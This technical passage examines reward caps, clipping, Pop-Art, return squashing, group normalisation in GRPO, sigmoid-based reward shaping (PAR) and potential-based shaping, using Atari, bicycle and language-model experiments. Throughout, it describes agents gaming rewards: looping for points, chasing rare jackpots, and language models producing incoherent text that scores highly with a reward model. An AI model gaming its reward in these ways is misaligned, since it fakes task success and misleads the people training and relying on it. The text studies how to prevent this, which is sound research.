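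Those averages combine large gains in some games, such as Centipede and Gopher, with large losses in others, such as Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet and a ghost are both worth 1 after clipping, although a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points in the game. The clipped agent did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

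In Time Pilot, clipping helped by accident. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, under which both agents effectively planned only a dozen or so seconds ahead. Pursuing the large reward put the Pop-Art agent in a worse position too far ahead for it to take into account.

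Pohlen and colleagues squashed the predicted returns. Their transformed Bellman operator has the network learn h(Q), where Q is the expected return from an action and

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

This function turns 100 into about 10 and 10,000 into about 199. To compute a training target, the method undoes the squashing on the prediction for the next state, adds the reward in ordinary units, and squashes the result:

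h(r + γ · h⁻¹(largest predicted value in the next state)).

Pohlen and colleagues prove that the best policy is unchanged when the environment is deterministic, because h always increases and the best action therefore keeps the highest value. Atari fits this condition well. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that the console is deterministic by design and that most of the randomness comes from a random number of idle moves that researchers add at the start of each game.

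When outcomes are random, the method squashes them before averaging, so it behaves like a soft cap. Suppose chance decides the result of each of the three strategies from the earlier example in a single step. The intended strategy, which pays 10 with probability 0.9, has a squashed value of 2.2. The jackpot exploit, which pays 100,000 with probability 0.001, falls to 1.3. The reliable exploit stays ahead of both at 2.4. The method only partly protects against jackpots, because h has no maximum. A jackpot above about 176,000 with the same probability would overtake the intended strategy again.

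Pohlen and colleagues tested the method on 42 games. Their larger network outscored an average human on 40 of them and scored 211 in Bowling. Squashing can explain only part of these results, because the agent also learned from human demonstrations and used a discount factor of 0.999, with an extra training term to keep learning stable. When they removed only the squashing, in tests on six games, training remained stable but performance was significantly worse. Replacing it with Pop-Art also gave significantly worse results overall. They suggest this was because the demonstrations put very large rewards into the first batches, before Pop-Art's running averages could adjust.

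Pop-Art did better in other systems. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent learned all 57 games at once. With Pop-Art, its median score was 110 per cent of human performance with clipped rewards and 101 per cent with unclipped ones. Without Pop-Art, its median score was barely 60 per cent with clipped rewards and close to zero with unclipped ones.

No single method has replaced the others. Clipping remained the usual choice in Atari research for years. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes squashing as the dominant method for agents that train on unclipped rewards, including Agent57, then the strongest Atari agent. Researchers still test Pop-Art, as in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), where an agent played a simple game called Catch. When all rewards were multiplied by 1,000, the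 agent scored 0.996 with Pop-Art and 0.002 without it. With or without Pop-Art, it learned the game at the normal scale and failed when rewards were divided by 1,000.

These experiments show that a low per-step cap changes how an agent plays, sometimes for the better, and that training can be stable without one. They did not test whether clipping prevents exploits. Replacing clipping with Pop-Art keeps training stable but restores the incentive to pursue rare, large rewards, because the agent is again maximising the full return.

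### A total cap and the remaining allowance

A total cap of C replaces an episode's return G with min(G, C). An agent that exploits a reward loop can then earn no more than C, however long the loop runs. However, the best action then depends on how much reward the agent has already earned.

Suppose an agent has one decision left before the episode ends. It can take a sure reward of 1 or a 20 per cent chance of 10. If it is 1 short of the cap, the sure reward is worth 1 and the gamble only 0.2, because a win can add only 1. If it is 10 short, the gamble is worth 2 and is the better choice. The preference switches when the agent is 5 short of the cap.

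An agent that observes its current situation but not its earnings so far has to act the same way in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, always taking the sure reward earns 1 on average and always gambling earns 1.1. An agent that also observes how much more it can earn under the cap can average 1.5. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the decision, and a total cap breaks this assumption unless the state includes the agent's earnings so far.

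The remedy is to include the remaining allowance in the state. Call it m, starting at m₀ = C. After each reward r it becomes

m_new = (m − r)/γ.

Dividing the remaining allowance by γ accounts for discounting. With a cap of 10 and γ = 0.9, a first reward of 1 leaves an allowance of 9. The next reward is multiplied by 0.9, so it would have to be 9/0.9 = 10 to reach the cap.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study this kind of bookkeeping in general. They track a quantity called the stock, which starts at a value that the designer chooses and follows the rule

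stock_new = (stock + r)/γ.

If the stock starts at −C, it equals the negative of the remaining allowance. They credit the idea to Bäuerle and Ott (2011), who used it to maximise conditional value-at-risk, the average return in, say, the worst 5 per cent of episodes.

That problem is closely related to a total cap. The capped return can be written as

min(G, C) = C + min(G − C, 0),

so maximising its average is the same as minimising the average shortfall below C. Bäuerle and Ott's method solves this shortfall problem for different values of C and then picks the value that gives the best result for the worst episodes. A total cap thus makes an agent averse to risk near the cap, because extra gains above C count for nothing while shortfalls count in full.

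Ávila Pires and colleagues also show when step-by-step planning on the enlarged state finds the best policy. If episodes have a fixed maximum length and there is no discounting, it works for the average of any function of the return, including a hard cap or a sigmoid. In discounted tasks without an end, their guarantee requires that the function never change too steeply and that multiplying every outcome by γ not change the agent's preferences between gambles. The shortfall min(x, 0) meets both requirements, but a sigmoid of the total fails the second. A designer who prefers a smooth limit therefore needs to track different quantities. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) handled continuous, increasing functions by tracking the discounted total so far and the current discount separately.

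A total cap does not require a new learning algorithm. A theorem in the 2025 paper converts an objective of this kind into ordinary step-by-step rewards. When no reward is negative, the agent under this conversion receives at each step min(r, m), the smaller of the reward r and the remaining allowance m, so it receives nothing once the allowance is used up. The discounted sum of these capped rewards is exactly min(G, C).

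Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent called DηN, a variant of DQN that takes the stock as an extra input and predicts the whole distribution of returns. It learned effectively in small grid worlds and in the Atari game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could obtain various specific scores within a range, depending on the starting stock. This is evidence that a neural network can learn to adjust its behaviour to what it has already earned, but not that it would avoid exploits, since the aim was to control the score.

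Penalties complicate a cap on total reward. If the designer adds up all rewards and penalties and caps the sum at the end, an agent that has earned 13 under a cap of 10 can break a vase, incur a penalty of 2, and still finish at the cap. If the designer instead stops the running total at 10, the penalty lowers it to 8, but an agent that can repeat a rewarded action can earn the 2 back. Capping only the task reward and then subtracting penalties avoids both problems.

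### Ties and indifference at the cap

A cap on total reward can remove a loop's advantage over the intended task without making the task score higher than the loop. For example, if a boat earns 100 points by racing and 120 by circling, circling still scores higher under a cap of 110. Under any cap of 100 or less, the two strategies tie. Which one the agent learns then depends on the details of training, and it may well learn the loop first if the loop's points are easy to find.

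Even the tie depends on every race earning the same score. If half of all races earn 80 and half earn 120, a cap of 100 reduces their average to 90, while a loop that always reaches 100 still earns 100. The cap therefore favors the more consistent strategy, as it did among the single gambles.

Capping the score alone cannot make racing better than circling, because the score doesn't measure whether the boat finished. The designer could instead cap only the points from targets, say at 50, and give a separate 100 points for finishing, so that circling would earn at most 50. This works only if the designer can recognise a finish and the agent cannot fake one.

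Once the agent has reached a total cap, every action has the same value if it cannot lose reward afterwards. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a reward for one task implicitly makes the agent indifferent to everything else in the environment. At the cap, the agent is indifferent to the task as well, so a boat has no incentive to stop crashing and a cleaning robot has no incentive to turn off the tap.

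The indifference can begin before the agent has received any reward. Suppose a task gives a reward of 20, the cap is 10 and γ is 0.9. The agent can wait six steps before starting, because the discounted reward is still about 10.6. A seventh step would bring it below the cap.

One solution is to end the episode when the allowance runs out, and the framework of Ávila Pires and colleagues lets the ending depend on the stock. This is easy in a game, but a robot in an office is still there after the episode ends, and someone has to make sure it stops safely.

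Another option is to penalize the agent for any distance above or below a target, so that it does best by landing exactly on it. In one example, an optimal agent that starts with a stock of −3 collects three apples and no more. Such an agent has a reason to leave a loop once it has earned enough. But if it overshoots, a loss brings it closer to the target. If the target is 10 and its total is 12, a penalty of 2 for breaking a vase would improve its result.

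## What training does with large rewards and with bounded ones

An ideal agent compares strategies by their expected reward, including strategies it has never tried, but a learning agent has only the rewards from its own attempts. The learning agent may never discover an exploit that an ideal agent would choose, or it may adopt one after a single lucky success. A cap does little to stop the agent from finding an exploit by chance, but it changes how much training reinforces the exploit once found.

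### Finding an exploit

If each attempt at an exploit succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

The jackpot exploit succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, so the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 100 attempts, 50 per cent after 693 and 63 per cent after 1,000.

Training may discourage the jackpot exploit before it first succeeds. If the agent tries the intended strategy, the jackpot exploit and the reliable exploit equally often, and the jackpot has not yet succeeded, the average reward is (9 + 0 + 9.9)/3 = 6.3. Each failed attempt at the jackpot then has an advantage of −6.3, so training makes such attempts rarer. If the agent gives up after 200 failures, there is an 82 per cent chance that the exploit never succeeds during training.

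A successful attempt has an advantage of almost 100,000, enough to outweigh nearly 16,000 failures. With the reward capped at 10, the advantage is 3.7, which is too small to outweigh one failure.

Language models get many attempts during training. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Jiayi Fu and colleagues trained on about 33,000 prompts and, in their main method, sampled one response per prompt in each pass through the prompts. A kind of response that occurs once in 10,000 samples has a 96 per cent chance of appearing in one pass. For a one-in-a-million response, the chance is 3 per cent, or 23 per cent with eight samples per prompt.

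These figures assume that q stays constant, but training changes it. A response that contains a little of whatever the reward model overrates may score slightly higher than similar responses, and training can then move towards the full exploit in small steps. A reward model also normally gives the same text the same score every time, so a rare jackpot becomes a reliable exploit if training makes that response common.

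### Probability times advantage

In the simplest kind of policy, each possible output y has its own number, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. On average, a policy-gradient update changes the number for y in proportion to

π(y) · A(y),

the output's probability multiplied by its advantage. An exploit with a probability of one in a million and an advantage of a million has a product of 1. A good answer with a probability of 0.1 and an advantage of 2 has a product of 0.2, so on average training pushes the exploit five times as hard. If a cap limits the exploit's advantage to 10, its product falls to 0.00001.

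In practice, the push varies greatly from run to run. A run of 33,000 samples will probably not include the exploit. If it does, that one sample contributes 1,000,000 to the total update, while the 3,300 or so good answers together contribute about 6,600.

Practical algorithms reduce the effect of a single very large reward on training. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Fu and colleagues used in their main experiments, raising a sampled token's probability beyond a set limit in one round of updates doesn't improve the objective any further. Their version also rescales the advantages within each batch. This keeps the update to a manageable size, but one enormous advantage leaves the others in its batch close to zero.

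### One large reward in a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and its standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation).

Suppose a group has G outputs, where G now stands for the size of the group. All but one earn a reward of a, and the remaining output earns a + d. The mean is a + d/G, so the highest reward is d(G − 1)/G above it. The standard deviation is d√(G − 1)/G. Dividing gives an advantage of

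√(G − 1)

for the best output and −1/√(G − 1) for each of the others. The difference d cancels. In a group of eight, the best output gets about +2.65 whether it beats the rest by 0.01 or by a million.

No output in a group of G can have an advantage above √(G − 1). The squared advantages add up to G whenever the rewards are not all equal, as *TRiMS* (2026) points out for rewards of 0 and 1. The advantages themselves add up to zero, so if one output has advantage A, the others add up to −A and their squares add up to at least A²/(G − 1). A² + A²/(G − 1) therefore cannot exceed G, which gives the limit. Some implementations divide by the slightly larger "unbiased" standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) describes, and this lowers the limit for a group of eight to 2.47.

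Normalisation can therefore make a jackpot unattractive without a cap. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two outputs per group, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. If one output comes from the intended strategy and the other attempts the jackpot exploit, the intended strategy earns more 89.9 per cent of the time, the exploit earns more 0.1 per cent of the time, and they tie the remaining 10 per cent. The intended strategy's average advantage is about +0.9, even though its expected reward is less than a tenth of the exploit's.

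Normalisation shrinks large reward differences, but it also magnifies small ones. Suppose the reliable exploit earns a reward of 10.1, slightly more than the 10 for doing the task. When paired with the intended strategy, it gets the higher reward whenever it succeeds, and its average advantage is +0.98. A cap of 10 turns most of those wins into ties and reduces the average advantage to +0.09. Under GRPO, a cap matters most for exploits that succeed often and earn even slightly more than the task.

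### A cap inside the group

A single exploit can also shrink the difference in advantage between the other outputs. If one output in a group of eight earns 100 through an exploit, three earn 1 by doing the task, and four fail and earn 0, the mean is 12.9 and the standard deviation is 32.9. The exploit's advantage is +2.65, each success gets −0.36 and each failure gets −0.39. Training therefore discourages the correct outputs almost as strongly as the incorrect ones.

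A cap of 1 gives the exploit the same reward as the successes. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, so the exploit and the successes get +1 and the failures get −1. Training again favours correct outputs over incorrect ones. It still reinforces the exploit, but less than half as strongly as before.

The cap's benefit depends on how often the model already succeeds. When k outputs in a group of G earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure has an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)), as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) both derive. The table applies this to groups of eight that contain one exploit with an uncapped reward of 100.

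| Genuine successes in the group | Exploit, no cap | Successes, no cap | Exploit and successes, cap of 1 | Failures, cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | none | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +2.65 | −0.36 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +2.65 | −0.37 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 | none |

If every genuine attempt fails, the cap makes no difference, because the exploit is still the only output with a reward. If every genuine attempt succeeds, all eight outputs tie under the cap, and training does not reinforce the exploit. A cap therefore protects training best on tasks the model can already do, while on tasks it cannot do, the model may learn only the rare exploit.

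Normalisation limits what the model can learn from rare exploits, but also from genuine successes on very hard tasks, which are rare too. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a success is about 32 standard deviations above the average for that problem, but normalising within a group of eight gives it an advantage of at most 2.65. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the group estimate severely understates the advantage of correct responses on extremely difficult prompts and overstates it on extremely easy ones.

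### When the size of the reward matters again

Some versions of GRPO omit the division by the group's standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this division changes what training optimises, but subtracting the mean does not. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") omits the division, so with rewards of 0 and 1 it directly increases the share of correct answers.

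Dropping the division by the standard deviation reduces the advantage of a lone success in a group of eight about threefold, from 2.65 to 0.875, but it increases the advantage of an uncapped exploit. In the group with one reward of 100, three of 1 and four of 0, the exploit's advantage rises to 87.1, while each success gets −11.9 and each failure −12.9. If the exploit's reward were 100,000, its advantage would be about 87,500. With a cap of 1, the exploit and the successes each get +0.5 and the failures −0.5.

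*TRiMS*, which trains models to reason more briefly, takes an intermediate approach: it subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Cutting off long answers had left some groups with very few successes, and dividing by those groups' small standard deviations greatly amplified these successes and made training unstable.

With uncapped rewards, this remedy would again let one exploit dominate. Suppose that in a batch of 100 groups of eight outputs, 99 groups each have four outputs that earn 1 and four that earn 0, and the last is the group with the reward of 100. The batch's standard deviation is 3.55, so the exploit gets +24.5 and a success in any other group gets only +0.14. With a cap of 1, both get +1. Designers who choose one of these variants to stabilise training therefore have more reason to cap rewards that could be very large.

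### Testing a ceiling and a sigmoid

Fu and colleagues ran their main comparison on Gemma2-2B, a small open language model from Google. They first trained it to imitate preferred responses and trained a reward model on the same preference data. They then used PPO to raise the score the reward model gave to the language model's responses. Every tenth of a pass through the training prompts, they measured this score on test prompts and asked another language model, DeepSeek-V3, whether it preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's.

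With the unmodified reward, the model learned to produce high-scoring nonsense. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, it strung together technical and aerospace terms incoherently. A similar model, trained on another dataset, was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas. It described Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but did not compare the prices.

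Models trained with several of the methods began to hack the reward when the average score reached about 6. Some ceilings reduced this hacking, including one that replaced r with min(r, 5). The hacking was common by the end of training, so the experiment tests caps on exploits that the models had learned to use regularly and provides no direct evidence about exploits that rarely succeed.

The method that Fu and colleagues recommend is called Preference As Reward (PAR). It compares the score r of a response with the scores of M responses to the same prompt from the reference model:

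r_PAR = (1/M) Σ σ(r − r_ref,m), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid σ turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1. Under the usual way of training reward models, this number is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference response. A response that scores 2 points above the reference earns 0.88. An exploit that scores 100 points above the reference earns almost exactly 1, only 0.12 more.

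Subtracting the reference score matters because reward models give higher scores on some prompts than on others, regardless of response quality. If ordinary responses to a prompt score 5, the sigmoid of the raw score is almost flat around that value, and the model learns little. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, while a sigmoid without any reference did much worse. Subtracting the reference without applying the sigmoid also did significantly worse than PAR.

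The table compares PAR with the alternatives after one pass through the training prompts. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, and are adjusted for the judge's tendency to prefer longer responses. The starting model's rate is 50 per cent by definition. The last column gives results for the checkpoint of each run that had the highest win rate on the separate test prompts. In the formulas, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores.

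| Method | Reward used in training | Win rate after one pass (%) | Win rate at selected checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | r | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Mean and standard deviation | (r − μ)/s | 0.0 | 69.9 |
| Running clip | r, limited to between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − high reference score) | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Min-max | (r − lowest)/(highest − lowest) | 67.0 | 69.0 |
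| PAR | average of σ(r − reference score) | 70.8 | 69.4 |
| WARM | score from a reward model with averaged weights | 60.7 | 70.0 |
| ODIN | quality score, separated from length | 0.0 | 69.0 |
| Reg | score from a reward model trained to avoid large scores | 0.0 | 69.4 |

Every method, including the unmodified reward, produced a good model at some point, and the differences appeared when training continued past it. PAR thus prevented a collapse but did not raise the best performance, so a designer who stopped each run at the right moment would have gained little from it. Choosing that moment requires a better measure of quality than the reward model, such as the DeepSeek-V3 judge. When no such measure is available during training, a reward that stays safe to optimise for longer is more valuable.

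When training continued for a second pass, the win rates of min-max and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed high. Across the shaping methods, the predicted preference matched the judge's verdicts well up to about 0.8, after which the win rate dropped. With one reference response, a preference of 0.8 means the response's reward is about 1.4 points above the reference's. PAR's slope there is still 0.16, nearly two-thirds of its maximum, so training still pushes past the point where the reward model becomes unreliable, though less strongly.

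### Large rewards and the critic

PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each point in a response. The advantage depends on the gap between this prediction and the reward that follows, so an inaccurate critic misdirects updates.

The critic learns by reducing its squared error. If it predicts 1, a return of 2 gives a squared error of 1, while a return of 100 gives 9,801, so one such response can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones in the critic's training. Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards make the critic's task harder, and that its errors pass into the advantages and make the policy change too aggressively. In their loss curves, the critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR than with the unmodified reward.

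They support this with a theorem that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)² when every reward lies between −1 and 1. This bound is infinite when γ is 1, the usual choice for language models, but a simpler argument covers that case. PAR gives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the response, and any quantity in that range has a variance of at most 0.25. The per-token KL penalties add some variance to the return.

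An unstable critic cannot be the whole explanation, because dividing rewards by their running standard deviation also keeps them at a moderate size, and training with that method still collapsed completely.

### Why the running clip failed

The running clip caps the reward, but training with it ended with a win rate of zero and responses more than three times as long as the starting model's. A probable reason, inferred from the formula and not tested in the paper, is that the ceiling rises with the policy's own scores. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the ceiling is 3, and if training raises the mean to 6 with the same standard deviation, the ceiling becomes 7. The model can always get more reward by raising its scores overall, because the clip only limits how far a single response can score above the mean.

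The fixed ceiling of 5 reduced hacking, which fits this explanation. Min-max's highest score also rises during training, but min-max changes the scale of the reward too, so it need not contradict the explanation. It divides every difference between responses by R, the range of the scores. Maximising r/R minus β times the KL divergence gives the same best policy as maximising r minus βR times the KL divergence. With a range of 10 and a coefficient of 0.01, min-max therefore acts much like the unmodified reward with a coefficient of 0.1, which reduced hacking in the same experiments. The running clip leaves most differences at full size, so its KL penalty stays weak.

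Min-max scaling would handle a rare, very large reward badly. After a single score of 100, the difference between scores of 0 and 1 would shrink to 0.01 for as long as 100 remained the maximum. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* suggests that this sensitivity to extreme scores is one reason min-max gave inconsistent results in its tests.

Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed the log-sigmoid transform in 2024 for combining several rewards. Like PAR, it flattens at high scores, but it keeps falling steeply at low scores, so it puts the most pressure on improving bad responses. The version in this comparison was centred on the estimated 85th percentile of the reference scores, whereas PAR averages over the reference responses. The log-sigmoid therefore starts to flatten at a higher score, which may be why it was less effective against reward hacking.

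### A weaker effect under GRPO

In GRPO, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Min-max scaling and division by the running standard deviation only shift or rescale the rewards, so neither changes the advantages in a group whose rewards all use the same running statistics.

Normalisation partly undoes the effect of a sigmoid. Suppose four responses score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. The sigmoid makes their rewards almost equal, between 0.993 and 0.9997. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation spreads them out again, and the best response gets an advantage of +0.91, compared with +1.34 without the sigmoid. A hard cap at 5 points above the reference makes all four rewards identical, so normalisation cannot spread them out again.

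This may explain why PAR helped less in the GRPO experiments. With the unmodified reward, the score of the model based on Llama3.1-8B kept rising between about steps 1,700 and 4,200, while its win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52. With PAR, the win rate fell only to about 0.62. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, ended at about 0.74.

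PAR had less reward hacking to prevent on other models. Gemma2-2B remained stable under GRPO with or without PAR, and Gemma2-9B showed mild hacking late in training in both cases. Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better without PAR, with a final win rate of 0.84 against 0.81.

The contrast was much larger with A2C, an algorithm that uses a critic but lacks PPO's limit on changes in probability. Without PAR, Gemma2-2B's score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 as its win rate declined. The score then fell to 1.7 and the win rate to 0.40. With PAR, the win rate stayed near 0.74. Fu and colleagues attribute GRPO's greater stability to reward normalisation, but the results on Llama3.1-8B show that normalisation alone does not prevent hacking.

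### Slower learning and lost distinctions

A bounded reward must flatten somewhere, which weakens the incentive to improve there. The sigmoid's slope, σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), is 0.25 at x = 0 and about 0.007 at x = 5. Raising a response's score from 0 to 1 above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the first increase offsets the penalty for up to 2.3 nats of extra divergence from the reference policy, and the second for at most 0.04.

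The sigmoid is nearly flat at high scores, so the model learns little from raising them further. This is intended if high scores are unreliable, but if they are accurate, the model misses real improvements. The sigmoid is equally flat at low scores, so a model that starts 5 points below the reference also learns slowly. PAR avoids this at the start of training because the model begins as a copy of the reference. Fu and colleagues also tried a bounded function that rises slowly at first and faster later. Training with it was slower than with PAR early on and still led to hacking towards the end.

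A hard cap lets the reward rise with the score at the full rate up to the limit, then holds it constant. With a cap of 5, scores of 5.1 and 9 both earn a reward of 5, so training does not reinforce the 9 more strongly than the 5.1.

Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every response reaches the cap, because their rewards are equal. If each response has a 0.99 probability of reaching the cap, all eight responses in a group reach it 92 per cent of the time. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same effect with rewards of 0 and 1. As accuracy rises, the advantages of correct responses shrink towards zero, while those of the few incorrect responses become more negative. The model then learns mainly from its mistakes, and much of the computation spent on sampling is wasted.

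The selected checkpoints in the PPO comparison suggest that these drawbacks can be small. PAR's win rate was 69.4 per cent, about one percentage point below that of the unmodified reward. But the reward model in that experiment became unreliable at high scores, so scores above the limit held little useful information.

### A threshold instead of a cap

Haichuan Wang and colleagues, in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, asked which bounded reward gives the user the highest average utility when a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. They describe a game in which a designer with this goal assigns every response a reward between 0 and B, and the model then adopts the policy that maximizes that reward minus the KL penalty. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds.

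In one example, a model initially gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses these values as rewards and β is 1, the model gives the neutral answer only 23 per cent of the time after training, because the values are too close together to overcome its initial bias. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, it gives the neutral answer 69 per cent of the time, and the user's average utility rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

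The general solution depends on how a small change in one reward affects the average. Let u(y) be the user's utility for response y, and let U be the average utility under the current policy. Raising the reward for y slightly changes U at a rate of

(1/β) · π(y) · (u(y) − U).

This is again a probability multiplied by an advantage. It is positive for every response better than U, the average that the final policy achieves, so the designer should raise the rewards of those responses to the maximum B and lower all others to 0. Unlike a plain cap, which leaves rewards below the limit unchanged, this threshold reward widens the gap between responses just above U and those just below it.

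The bound B still limits how far the policy can move. With rewards between 0 and B, the KL divergence from the starting model is at most B/β. In the paper's tests of caps alone, a reward model steered Qwen3-8B as it generated text, without retraining. At high reward strengths, the uncapped method scored higher, but GPT-4 rated fewer than 40 per cent of its responses as good as or better than the unsteered model's. Caps of 2 and 5 on the reward for each candidate token lowered the scores and improved GPT-4's ratings. With the cap of 2, there was no sign of hacking even at the highest strength tested.

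Another experiment compared a plain cap with a smoothed version of the threshold reward, B · σ(α(r − m)), where m is the estimated threshold and α sets how sharp the transition is. The model was steered with either ARGS, which applies the reward model directly to partial responses, or controlled decoding, which trains a separate network to predict the reward of the finished response. The table gives the average reward-model score of the responses. Without steering, the average was 2.95.

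| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Plain cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centred on the sample mean | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Smoothed threshold reward | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The plain cap eliminated almost the entire gain from steering with controlled decoding but made little difference with ARGS. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the cap treating excellent and merely acceptable responses the same. The settings they describe imply that the cap for controlled decoding was 10, far above the average score, so their explanation holds only if many responses scored above 10. Some of the difference might instead come from variation in training the prediction network.

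These averages come from the same reward model that steered the responses, so they cannot reveal hacking. As a separate check, GPT-4 rated the threshold method's responses at least as good as those from uncapped steering in 75 per cent of comparisons for ARGS and 64 per cent for controlled decoding. These figures include ties, and the comparisons did not include the plain cap.

The theorem assumes that the designer's reward model measures the user's utility correctly. If an exploit scores above the threshold, it receives the full B, the same as the best genuine response. Wang and colleagues suggest using the threshold reward in GRPO training but leave that for future work. With a hard threshold, every reward would be either 0 or B, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would cancel B. The designer would then have to control how far the model moves through the strength of the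 KL penalty rather than through B.

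## Charging the agent for moving away from the goal

A per-step cap set above the ordinary rewards doesn't stop an agent from collecting small rewards in a loop, and a cap on the total can at best make the loop worth the same as the task. A designer can instead penalize the agent for the part of each loop that undoes its progress. The standard example is a simulated bicycle.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), a method that estimates the return from each action and updates its estimates after every step. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres from the start, and one neural network balanced the bicycle while another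 steered. An agent that steers at random will almost never reach a goal that far away, so a reward for arrival alone would give it little to learn from.

In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their remark that the reward function rewarded this circling.

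### What a lap earns

Suppose the rider earns a reward of 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it circles with a radius of 30 metres, its distance to the goal falls by 60 metres on one half of each lap and rises by 60 on the other, so each lap earns 60. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000. After 17 laps, or about 3.2 kilometres, the circling rider has earned 1,020 and is no closer to the goal than when it started.

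More generally, let approach pay a per metre and retreat cost b per metre. If the rider retreats x metres in all and ends up n metres closer, it must have approached by n + x metres. Ignoring discounting, its total is

a(n + x) − bx = an + (a − b)x.

When retreat carries no penalty, b is 0 and each metre of retreat lets the rider collect a further reward of a by covering that metre again. When the penalty for a metre of retreat equals the reward for a metre of approach, the second term disappears, so only net progress counts and a lap gives a total reward of zero.

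Klassen shows how an agent can gain by delaying the goal when moving away from it carries no extra penalty. A rider moves along a short row of positions, receiving −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the end. If each move toward the end also earns a bonus of 3, one move forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = 1. The rider can repeat this pair of moves as often as it likes before collecting the 100, adding 1 to its total each time.

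The same flaw can appear when the reward is for something other than travelling. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent with an extra reward for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball, move away and touch it again instead of trying to win.

### Equal charges under discounting

Equal charges cancel exactly only if the agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rider that moves one step nearer (+1) and then one step back (−1) earns

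1 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01,

because the loss comes later.

The profit is larger on longer loops, where more time passes between gain and loss. A rider that approaches for 60 steps and then retreats for 60 earns about 20.5 from one loop, and about 29 in total if it loops forever. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 steps away earns about 100 from the approach alone, so the rider should still prefer the goal. But it should also prefer looping to standing still, or to any other task with a return below about 29.

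Some benchmarks penalize moving away from the goal as much as they reward moving toward it. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, which test whether agents can reach a target while avoiding hazards, the reward at each step is the previous distance to the goal minus the current distance, multiplied by a coefficient. An agent that discounts future rewards can come out slightly ahead by approaching first and retreating later, because the later penalty is discounted more.

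### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a charge that removes this profit. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which scores how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The formula multiplies the new state's potential by γ, which compensates for the delay before the agent can lose that potential again. Evan Porteus had published a similar result in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.

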